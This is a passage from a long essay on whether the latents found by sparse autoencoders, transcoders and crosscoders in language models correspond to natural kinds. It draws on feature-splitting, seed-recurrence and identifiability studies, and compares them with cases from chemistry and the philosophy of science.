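Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2. Some latents in the larger dictionaries closely resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues therefore tried to break the latents of a large dictionary into parts. They trained a second autoencoder to rebuild the dictionary's 49,152 directions, instead of activations, from only 2,304 second-level latents. It used about four latents for each direction.

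The results are often easy to understand. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", but also less expected parts such as words that start with a capital E. The parts of a rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words that start with R. To test whether such labels were meaningful, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The second-level latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary small dictionary trained on the network itself.

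The small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and many latents in the large ones can be broken down further. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a set of canonical units.

The evidence that latents are not atomic is weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The second-level latents explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so they missed much of what distinguishes one latent from another. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" describe Max Planck as well as they describe Einstein, and whatever makes the latent respond to Einstein in particular may be in the part that the second autoencoder didn't reconstruct. Writing a direction as a sum of others also doesn't show that it is a compound. Cat, for example, is half the sum of cat+car and cat−car. The Einstein parts are more impressive because they are few and recognisable,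 but they too come from an autoencoder with a particular dictionary size and a sparsity constraint. A third autoencoder could presumably break "scientist" into parts as well.

The experiments show even less about networks. Autoencoders of different sizes divide features differently, but a network could still have canonical units that all of them miss. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist. They studied only two language models, and their dictionaries were all far smaller than the largest that others have trained, which have tens of millions of latents.

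### Two, four or twenty features

Even with complete access to a simple network, it may be unclear how many features it has. Lawrence Chan, an AI alignment researcher, gave an example in February 2026. A model names the type of object in a picture. Blue eggs are "bleggs", blue cubes are "blubes", red eggs are "reggs" and red cubes are "rubes". Suppose that one layer represents how red and how cube-shaped the object is, and the next layer uses this to choose the word. Suppose also that researchers have examined the model on twenty pictures.

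The layer seems to have two features, redness and cubeness. But one can also describe it as having four, one for each type of object, or even twenty, one for each picture, with a list of what the model does with each. All three descriptions are accurate for the twenty pictures. Chan places them on a spectrum that runs from memorised cases, through groups of inputs that the model treats alike, to the "true" primitives, the variables the model actually computes with. An autoencoder might move the wrong way along this spectrum, towards memorised cases, as its dictionary grew from two latents to four and then to twenty.

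Descriptions at every level of detail can be useful. If a model treats all blue cubes alike, a tester can check four cases instead of every possible picture. Other facts are memorised individually. No rule connects one celebrity's birthday with another's, so a model that knows a thousand birthdays may need a thousand separate entries, and there would be no more general level to find.

The levels may still not be equally good for this model, because they allow different predictions. The list of twenty pictures doesn't help researchers predict anything about a twenty-first. The four types let them make a prediction about the next blue cube, but only if they have already seen some blue cubes. Redness and cubeness let them make one even if they have never seen a blue cube.

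Researchers can also test whether a model has separate features for colour and shape. Suppose changing a red egg into a red cube raises the model's score for the word "blube" by 4 points. If colour and shape contribute separately, changing a blue egg into a blue cube should raise the score by 4 points too. If it raises the score by 9, the model responds to blue cubes in a way that colour and shape don't explain separately, and the four types are more than a convenient summary. Effects that add up on one scale may multiply on another, so researchers would have to use the quantities that the model itself adds together.

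Primitives are hard to identify even in tiny networks. Chan knows of no definite examples outside toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, and one of these has been through three explanations. The network does modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. Researchers checked every possible input and concluded that part of the network multiplies two quantities, x and y. Chan later suggested that it multiplies by using squares, since

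xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

Further work found that the network was actually approximating an integral. Under the first explanation, the natural units are x and y. Under the second, they are x + y and x − y, much like cat+car and cat−car. Both explanations fitted the network's behaviour on every input, so behaviour alone could not show which units it used.

### A catalogue of every feature

In August 2024 Lewis Smith criticised what he called the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a network computes breaks down into directions, and that people can understand what each direction means by itself. A large enough catalogue of features would then completely describe the network. Smith, who was working on autoencoders at Google DeepMind at the time, accepted that networks represent many recognisable things as directions but doubted that they represent everything this way.

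One of Smith's objections concerns the level of detail. If "dog" is a concept, is "greyhound" one too, and if so, which of them should the network have a direction for? Listing more features doesn't answer this. An autoencoder with unlimited room could have one latent for each piece of training data, which would make it perfectly accurate but useless as an explanation. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which Funes, who has a perfect memory, gives every number its own name and can't see why this is the opposite of a number system.

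Another objection is that some parts of a computation mean nothing outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a counter like this, researchers who looked at the texts that activated it would probably find no pattern until they had worked out its role in the computation.

Smith also argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can know something without representing it anywhere in particular. His example is the chess program AlphaZero, which chooses a move after searching through many possible continuations. The reasons for its choice may be spread over the whole search. This is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems, because the search is a separate procedure that uses AlphaZero's network. But a network might itself apply a rule, such as how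 a knight moves, through many small habits, without having a feature for the rule.

If Smith is right, no list of features is complete, so no set of features is canonical. This doesn't settle whether any features are natural kinds. A counter could be an excellent functional kind on Khalidi's theory, because counters do the same job in many programs. Kinds also don't have to be indivisible, since chlorine is a natural kind and its atoms have parts.

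### Kinds within kinds

A realist could reply that chemistry has no single right level of detail, yet chemists did not make up its divisions. Chlorine belongs to the halogens, a group of elements that also includes fluorine and bromine. Chlorine atoms come in two stable forms, chlorine-35 and chlorine-37, which differ in mass. Each level supports its own predictions. Halogens combine with sodium, one atom to one, to form salts. Chlorine is a gas at room temperature, while bromine is a liquid. Chlorine-37 atoms move slightly more slowly on average than chlorine-35 atoms at the same temperature.

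By the same reasoning, "dog" and "greyhound" could both be features of a network, and dictionaries of different sizes might reveal different levels of the same hierarchy. If so, a realist should expect feature splitting.

This reply works only if the levels nest, with each narrow kind falling entirely within a single broader kind at each level. The base64 latents don't nest neatly. Two of them divide base64 text by character, into letters and digits, but the third picks out encoded ASCII, which is written in both. Blue squares are a clearer exception, because they fall within both the blue things and the squares, and neither of these groups contains the other. Einstein falls within at least three broader groups that overlap in the same way.

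Some philosophers, including Thomas Kuhn, have held that two kinds cannot overlap unless one contains the other. On that view, "blue" and "square" can't both be kinds. But this seems too strict even for physics and chemistry. Carbon atoms and radioactive atoms are both groups that support many predictions, and they overlap because a few carbon atoms are radioactive. Yet neither group contains the other, since most carbon atoms are not radioactive and all uranium atoms are.

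An overlap between two groups has a claim to be a kind in its own right if it has properties that the broader groups don't explain. Carbon-14 meets this test. It is both carbon and radioactive, but nobody could work out from these two facts that half of it decays in about 5,700 years. The blue squares in Smith's example fail it, because everything the network does with them follows from their being blue and being square. A realist can therefore accept some composites as kinds without having to defend every latent in a large dictionary.

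The Einstein latent could resemble either carbon-14 or a blue square. A language model may be able to report that Einstein worked in a patent office, which doesn't follow from his being a famous German scientist. Researchers could split the Einstein direction into the part that the second-level latents rebuild and the remainder, then add each to the model's activations separately. If the remainder makes the model write about patent offices and relativity, the latent is more like carbon-14. If only the rebuilt part has this effect, it is more like a blue square.

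### What current measurements can tell

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes that latents should correspond one to one with concepts, and calls latents that do so atomic interpretable units. It assumes that each layer has an ideal number of concepts, so a dictionary with fewer latents must leave out or combine concepts, and one with more must have duplicates or latents that are never active. The paper's tests can't find this number because they use a list of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. "Atomic" means only that an explanation at that level doesn't divide the unit further. The tests can therefore show that a dictionary is poor by the standards of a given level, but not which level is right.

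By those standards, many dictionaries are poor where it matters most, in their most active latents. Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 autoencoders. They had one language model describe what activates a latent, then asked a language model to use the description to rank three inputs by how strongly they activate it. Guessing would be right one time in six. The ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that account for the largest share of activity, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven types of autoencoder, but ideally the most active latents would have scored higher. They also had more near-duplicates, typically about 1.6 times as many as the average latent.

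Some of these near-duplicates look like composites of a new sort. Zhang and Wang describe how an autoencoder could replace a single colour latent with several, each responding to colour only in a certain context, such as one kind of sentence. They found a similar case in the language model Pythia-160M, where one latent responds mostly to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The two latents were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Yet adding either latent's direction to the model's activations had almost the same effect on the output, with a cosine of 0.94 between the two effects. Someone who classifies latents by what activates them will therefore count two kinds here, while someone who classifies them by their effects will count one. Neither latent is a subkind of the other, so they are not two levels of one hierarchy.

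Latents with closely matching directions appear to be active in separate places more often than they are nested. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of such pairs were active in largely separate places, while in 15.3% one latent was active mostly where the other was. This is a problem for realists who hoped that dictionaries would reveal a tidy hierarchy, but the pattern may reflect autoencoders more than the networks they are trained on. A broad latent sometimes stops responding to cases that a narrower latent covers, because activating both would increase the sparsity penalty. A "dog" latent could then be inactive for greyhounds even if the network treats greyhounds as dogs. To find out, researchers would have to examine the network directly and check whether it processes greyhounds the way it processes other dogs.

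## Do the same features turn up when the method, the training run or the network changes?

An autoencoder's latents may reflect the autoencoder more than the network. One way to check is to decompose the network with a different method and see whether the same features turn up.

### Independent routes to the same boundary

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher Wimsatt calls a thing robust if several independent ways of detecting it agree. People are confident that a table is real partly because they see and feel its edges in roughly the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. Similarly, if independent methods find the same division, it is unlikely that any one of them created it.

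*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) explains what makes evidence independent. Suppose a real feature has an 80% chance of turning up in any one search, while an artefact of the method has a 20% chance. Finding it once favours "real" over "artefact" by 4 to 1. A second search is independent if, once we know whether the feature is real, the first result doesn't help us predict the second. In that case the ratios multiply, and two successes favour "real" by 16 to 1. But suppose whatever produced the artefact in the first search also affects the second, so that an artefact found once has an 80% chance of turning up again. Then a second success leaves the ratio at 4 to 1.

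Agreement between methods has misled biologists before. In the 1950s and 1960s, they saw small structures called mesosomes inside bacteria, using several ways of preparing samples and both light and electron microscopes. Others purified mesosomes and tried to find out what they did. Most scientists now think sample preparation created them. Wimsatt describes a similar failure in theoretical work. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models of evolution implied that selection between groups rarely matters, but each model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, all of which biased the models toward that result.

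Sharing an assumption does no harm if the assumption is secure, as the optics behind two microscopes may be. The sparsity penalty is not secure in this way. If it favours a single latent for blue squares, two autoencoders with different seeds will both tend to learn one, whether or not the network has such a feature. So the value of each change depends on which rival explanation it can rule out:

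| What changes | What agreement could rule out | What the two routes still share |
|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder's seed | An accident of the autoencoder's starting point | The network, the data, the loss and the dictionary size |
| The method | A quirk of one method's loss | The network and usually the data |
| The network's seed | An accident of one network's training | The network's design and its training data |
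| The whole network | A quirk of one design | Often much of the data, and the way researchers compare the results |

Passing the first test is weak evidence for a feature because it is the easiest to pass. Failing it is more worrying.

### Matching two sets of latents

Latents come in no particular order, so latent 12 in one run has nothing to do with latent 12 in another. Researchers pair them up by the cosine similarity of their directions. Suppose that two runs learn three latents each, with these similarities:

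| | Latent P in run 2 | Latent Q in run 2 | Latent R in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" in run 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "Dog" in run 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| "Wheel" in run 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The simplest rule matches each latent to the most similar one in the other run. Cat and dog both match P, and wheel matches R. With a cut-off of 0.7, a common choice, two of the three latents count as recurring. The stricter rule pairs latents one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It pairs cat with P, dog with Q and wheel with R, for a total of 2.15, and only cat passes the 0.7 cut-off. Dog also passes at 0.6, and all three pass at 0.5.

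The choice of rule matters much less in real dictionaries than it does here. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents picked out by the two rules overlapped by about 98%. The cut-off is harder to defend, because a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is far from the same direction. Latent A can match B, and B can match C, while A and C are at right angles, so "matches" can't simply mean "is the same feature as".

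Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether matched latents are active on the same tokens (words or pieces of words). The typical correlation between activations was 0.90 for matched latents and at most 0.03 for a latent and its second-best match. Most matches at 0.7 therefore seem to be genuine.

### A new seed for the autoencoder

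Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same data in the same order, so only the seed differed. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched those of the same latent in the other run, with a similarity of 0.7 or more. The two runs shared 42% of their latents. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 latents shared 30%.

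Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders to test whether each run finds a different sample from one long list of features, which enough runs would find in full. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the others. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline in unmatched latents better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some would remain unmatched however many runs were added.

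Many of the unmatched latents were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words. So a latent can have a clear meaning and still depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

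Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. With 16,384 latents on another layer of Pythia-160M, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. That average could still leave four latents in ten without a good match, for example if 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the other 40% had 0.55, so it conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results, so their average shows what is achievable rather than what is typical.

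Dictionary size makes a large difference. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compared pairs of runs at three sizes, as its 2026 results show:

| Latents in each dictionary | Latents with a match in the other run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

As the dictionary grows, a smaller share of its latents match across seeds, but the number that match still rises by thousands.

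In the most detailed study so far, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5% of them. The stable latents accounted for most of the autoencoders' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. More training reduced the share that rarely reappeared, but only to about 8%.

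### Why latents fail to recur

A latent that doesn't recur isn't necessarily noise. The unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly lay in a limited region of the activation space, which was nearly the same in every run. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run. They also found the plane but divided it along different directions each time, so a latent from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

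This is the problem of cat and cat+car again. The plane that contains both directions can be a fact about the network even if the autoencoder has no stable way to choose axes within it. A realist could say that the plane is the unit, as the whole circle of weekdays may be. But the 20 features in the artificial data existed separately, so unstable axes don't prove that there are no right ones.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more specific cause. In GPT-2, the latents that mattered most to the model were less reliable than latents chosen at random, the opposite of what one would expect. About 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

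The top latents differ between seeds because a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the layer's activations. Delisle and Tan used TopK autoencoders, a common type that keeps the *k* most active latents for each input and has no penalty on the size of activations. Such an autoencoder can rebuild the dominant direction with one latent that points along it, or with two that point 30 degrees to either side, so that their sideways parts cancel. Training favors neither solution, so different seeds arrive at different ones. A penalty on size favors the single latent, which needs a strength of 1, while the pair needs 0.58 each, or about 1.15 in total. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty of this kind, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%.

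This agreement is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because it depends partly on a preference that the researchers gave to every run. Their other remedy, which removed the dominant direction before training and left the loss unchanged, is more persuasive. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred in the affected models, but across whole dictionaries only 44% to 68% of latents did.

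Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show mathematically that, with enough data, two runs will learn the same features if training finds the best solution and the loss has only one, apart from the order of the latents. Whether there is only one best solution depends on the loss as well as on the network. Recurrence can therefore show that the loss has a definite best solution without showing that it was the right loss for studying the network.

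### A different method

Changing the method tests whether the features depend on the loss used to find them. A transcoder resembles an autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders for one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B and found that most of the latents shared between seeds corresponded to single neurons. In a dictionary of a million latents, only about 22,000 recurred, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron features.

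Here, inspecting neurons and training a dictionary identify many of the same units, though they are quite different methods. The methods are not fully independent, since the transcoder imitates a layer made of those neurons. But its training didn't require it to use one latent per neuron, and the latents that didn't correspond to neurons recurred much less often.

### A new seed for the network

Every comparison so far was made within a single network, so the features found might be accidents of that network. Cosine similarity between directions is meaningless across networks trained from different random seeds, because neuron 5 in one network has no connection with neuron 5 in the other. Researchers instead give both networks the same text and compare when their neurons are active.

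Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron in one network, they used 100 million tokens to find the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted the best correlation that random mixtures of neurons could achieve, and called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

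The few neurons that passed usually had clear meanings: some responded to a particular letter, one to the token after a comma, and one to medical text. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with five versions of GPT-2 Small and three cut-offs. At the last training checkpoint they examined, 11.3% of neurons were universal with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. Nobody has a principled reason to prefer one of these cut-offs, so the number of universal neurons is partly a matter of choice, although the choice doesn't affect how the neurons rank.

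Nandan and colleagues also report that silencing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while silencing all the others, about 94% of the total, changed them very little. This result is surprising and needs replication.

The low percentages are evidence against the idea that each neuron is a natural unit, but weaker evidence against features in general. If superposition is real, two networks could have the same features but spread them over different neurons, and comparing single neurons would miss nearly all of them.

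### Different networks

*Zoom In* suggested that different networks form analogous features, an idea called universality, and researchers now have several large-scale ways to test it. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) trained separate autoencoders on different language models and compared the results. Ghosh and colleagues report that this study found the features span similar spaces across models.

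A more direct approach is to train one dictionary on two networks at once. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains the method. A crosscoder combines both networks' activations for the same input into one list of latents, then uses that list to rebuild each network's activations. Researchers count a latent as shared if it helps to rebuild both. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does something similar for image models of different designs.

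These methods find many shared latents, but the loss favours them because one latent can reduce the error for both networks. A crosscoder will therefore tend to merge features that are merely correlated. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) concludes that the standard version overestimates how much two networks share when their activations are very different. It classified 18,940 latents as shared because they had similar strength in both networks, yet some of them pointed in exactly opposite directions. Such a latent could still mean the same thing in both networks, since separate networks needn't use the same axes, but equal strength doesn't prove that it does. It would be better to train a dictionary on each network separately and then match the latents by when they are active.

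### Agreement on geometry

The boldest claim about agreement between networks is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even if they differ in design, in training data, or in whether they learn from text or images. If they do, it would be natural to expect them to converge on the same features too.

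Part of the evidence has since weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks don't become more alike. Once they corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the networks still tended to share nearest neighbours. For example, a photograph of an owl tends to have the same other owl photographs nearest to it in two networks, although the distances differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports a link between a model's ability and its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by shared neighbours.

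Even perfect agreement on geometry wouldn't show that two networks have the same features. Suppose that one neuron in network A measures cat and another measures car, while network B uses the same space turned by 45 degrees:

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| A car | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| A cat and a car | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

In both networks, the cat and the car are 1.41 apart, and each is at a distance of 1 from the third picture. The networks are therefore identical on any score based on distances or neighbours, even though the neurons in A measure cat and car while those in B measure their sum and difference. Only a comparison of individual features can show a natural division between cat and car.

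*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection, based on what philosophers of mind call the disjunction problem. If a state occurs whenever there is a horse and sometimes when there is a cow in bad light, it might represent horses, or it might represent horses-or-cows-in-bad-light. Correlations alone can't settle which, no matter how many networks share them.

If many networks agree about neighbours, for example by grouping the same owls together, that is evidence that the grouping doesn't come from any one network. It may still come from the human-made data they share. This agreement also concerns the content of the representations, and the vehicles that carry that content could still differ in every network.

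### How much recurrence proves

Recurrence bears most directly on Slater's theory, which requires a cluster of properties to stay together when circumstances change, such as when the seed or network is new. The cluster has to include more than a direction. Song and colleagues had a language model compare descriptions of matched latents. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 scored 8.3 out of 10 for similarity of meaning, and the least similar pairs scored 1.7. This is encouraging, but two latents that read nearly the same direction of the same activations are almost certain to respond to similar text. It would be much better evidence if matched latents had similar effects on the output of separately trained networks.

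Khalidi's theory also requires a kind to have effects, so the results of silencing universal neurons are more relevant to it than any number of matched directions. On Boyd's theory, recurrence shows that there is something for a mechanism to explain, but not that a single mechanism explains it. The twenty imaginary curve detectors all behaved alike but had two kinds of wiring. An essentialist would learn even less from recurrence, because none of these comparisons tests for a shared microstructure. Recurrence between two seeds also does little to show that a category is a bottleneck in Franklin-Hall's sense, because two seeds are not equivalent to two inquirers with different aims.

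### Could a rare feature still be a kind?

Rarely active latents recur least. In the Pythia-160M dictionaries of Song and colleagues, matched latents had an average similarity of 0.51 if they were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 if they were active more than 26,700 times.

Rare features can be real too. Astatine is so rare in nature that two teams testing random rocks would almost certainly both miss it, yet it is as good a natural kind as iron. An autoencoder has a limited number of latents, and it can reduce its error more by using them for common features. Which rare features get the remaining latents may then depend on the random seed. The amount of training data also affects which features turn up. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on less data with a version trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents strictly matched after 5 million tokens,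 and 29% did after 50 million, although the smaller runs already reconstructed activations well.

Rarity explains only part of the instability. Lim and colleagues used a single training run to predict which latents would recur. Given one stable and one unstable latent, they could identify the stable one about 61% of the time from frequency alone, and about 82% of the time from how closely each latent's direction was surrounded by others in the same dictionary. Contrary to their expectation, latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur.

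The instability may also come from the networks themselves. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds agree less reliably when predicting rare words than common ones. If two networks predict different things about a rare subject, there is no reason to expect the same feature in both.

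Researchers could separate these possibilities by taking the latent for a rare feature, such as Supreme Court citations, from one run and training new autoencoders on data that includes thousands of those citations. If the latent then appeared in nearly every run, it was probably missing earlier because the citations were rare. But the extra citations might themselves lead the autoencoders to create the latent, so the researchers would also have to test, in several separately trained networks, whether changing the corresponding activations altered what each network wrote about court cases and little else.

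## Could the method be producing the divisions it finds?

Autoencoders that share a method can agree even if they have found nothing in the network, and running more of them won't show whether this has happened. Researchers have to work out whether the data are enough to determine a single answer, and then test the method on cases where they already know which features are present.

### When the data cannot decide

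If you know only that two numbers add up to 10, measuring their sum more precisely won't tell you what they are, because 3 and 7 have the same sum as 4 and 6. Statisticians would say the two numbers are not identifiable from their sum. A quantity is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data, so that enough data could in principle reveal the right one.

The same problem arises for features, even in a layer with only two neurons. Suppose that every picture produces one of four activations, measured from each neuron's average. Researchers can describe these activations using the neurons as axes, or they can turn the axes by any angle they like:

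| | Neurons as axes | Axes turned by 30° | Axes turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | (1, 0) | (0.87, −0.50) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Picture 2 | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.87) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Picture 3 | (−1, 0) | (−0.87, 0.50) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Picture 4 | (0, −1) | (−0.50, −0.87) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| Sum of the two sizes | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.41 |

Each column describes the activations perfectly, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one. A sparsity penalty that minimizes the sum of the sizes picks the neurons as axes.

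That choice is right if only one cause produced the activations for each picture. But suppose the network represents whether each picture was taken by day or night, and outdoors or indoors. Every picture has a value for both, so both causes are always active and the last column is correct. Its first number is positive for day and negative for night, and its second is positive for outdoors and negative for indoors. The sparsity rule still picks the first column, where one axis runs from "indoors by day" to "outdoors by night", and repeating the analysis would give the same wrong answer.

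More varied pictures would help in this case. A photograph taken outdoors at dusk would be at (0, 0.71) on the correct axes and (−0.5, 0.5) on the others, so adding many of them would make the sparsity rule favor the correct axes. But if the two causes were independent and followed the same bell curve, the activations would form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, and no number of pictures would reveal the axes.

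Psychologists faced this problem long before autoencoders, when they tried to explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying factors. They often chose the axes with a rule called Varimax, although the usual view was that no such rule could find the true factors. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) shows that Varimax can find them if the factors are leptokurtic, which means that extreme values are more common than on a bell curve. Sparse factors meet this condition, and researchers can check for it in the data. The day-and-night factor in the example does not meet it, because its values are never near zero and never extreme.

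### How sparse is sparse enough?

There are similar results for autoencoders. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable under certain conditions, including a limit on how many features an input can contain. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that autoencoders do not generally recover the true features in full, but can when features are so rare that an input almost never contains more than one. The GPT-2 autoencoders that Leask and colleagues studied had about 40 latents active at once. If that is any guide to how many features an input contains, language models are far from meeting this condition.

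Even a stable dictionary might not determine which latents are active. For example, a dictionary might contain three unit vectors in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The middle vector is the sum of the other two, so an autoencoder that may use up to two latents can reconstruct an activation along it with either one latent or two. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that some dictionaries have this problem however well the autoencoder reconstructs its data.

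Nelson and colleagues then redesigned the autoencoder to avoid this problem. Their version allows negative activations, discourages overlap between latents that are active together, and lets the encoder refine its answer in several steps. On artificial data, two runs activated almost exactly the same latents. The overlap between runs was 0.997 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.113 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. On activations from Pythia-160M, the full redesign reached only 0.375, slightly below the ordinary version's 0.398. Changing the ordinary version only to allow negative activations raised the overlap to 0.631. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Another possible explanation is that real activations, unlike the artificial ones, are not sums of items from a fixed list.

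### Recovering features that researchers planted

Runs can agree on a wrong answer, as in the day and night example, so a direct test needs data whose true features researchers already know.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made such data by choosing 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and adding together about 20 of them for each input. They set the autoencoders to the right number of features and the right number to activate, which nobody knows for a real network. In the more realistic version of the data, some features were much more common than others. The reconstructions from all four types of autoencoder captured about 71% of the variance in this data. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

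When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, one of the other types, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered just 3 of 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other methods' failures came from the methods themselves. Those failures were not apparent from their reconstructions, which were fairly good.

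Random directions are a crude substitute for a language model, and Korznikov and colleagues' features were independent of one another, unlike real features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a more realistic test, with a network built so that the output of each MLP (a block of neurons within a layer) is a sum of a few known directions, one for each active neuron. It compares an autoencoder trained on those outputs with a transcoder trained on the same block. The transcoder's directions were closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity about 53% higher. The choice of method therefore greatly affected what researchers found, even with known units and a network designed to be sparse.

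### Random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores can distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They trained autoencoders on a layer of Gemma 2 2B, both normally and in three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder was random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent.

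| BatchTopK autoencoder | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To test whether a single latent can detect a concept such as positive sentiment, researchers pick the latent that best separates positive from negative reviews and measure how accurately it classifies new ones. Guessing would score 0.5. For the editing test, they replace some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a perfect edit, the model outputs "Japan" as the country Paris is in but still outputs "French" as the language spoken there.

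The latents of the handicapped dictionaries were often easy to interpret too. When a language model used written descriptions of latents to predict which passages would activate them, its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained dictionary and 88% of the time for the one kept near its random start. One possible reason is that, among more than 70,000 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

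The trained dictionaries did better than the random ones in most of the comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues tested. They explained significantly more variance in all 30, and scored significantly higher in about two thirds of the comparisons on each of the other two tests in the table. The most successful handicap is less severe than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. That is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to its starting point. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

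### Networks that have learned nothing

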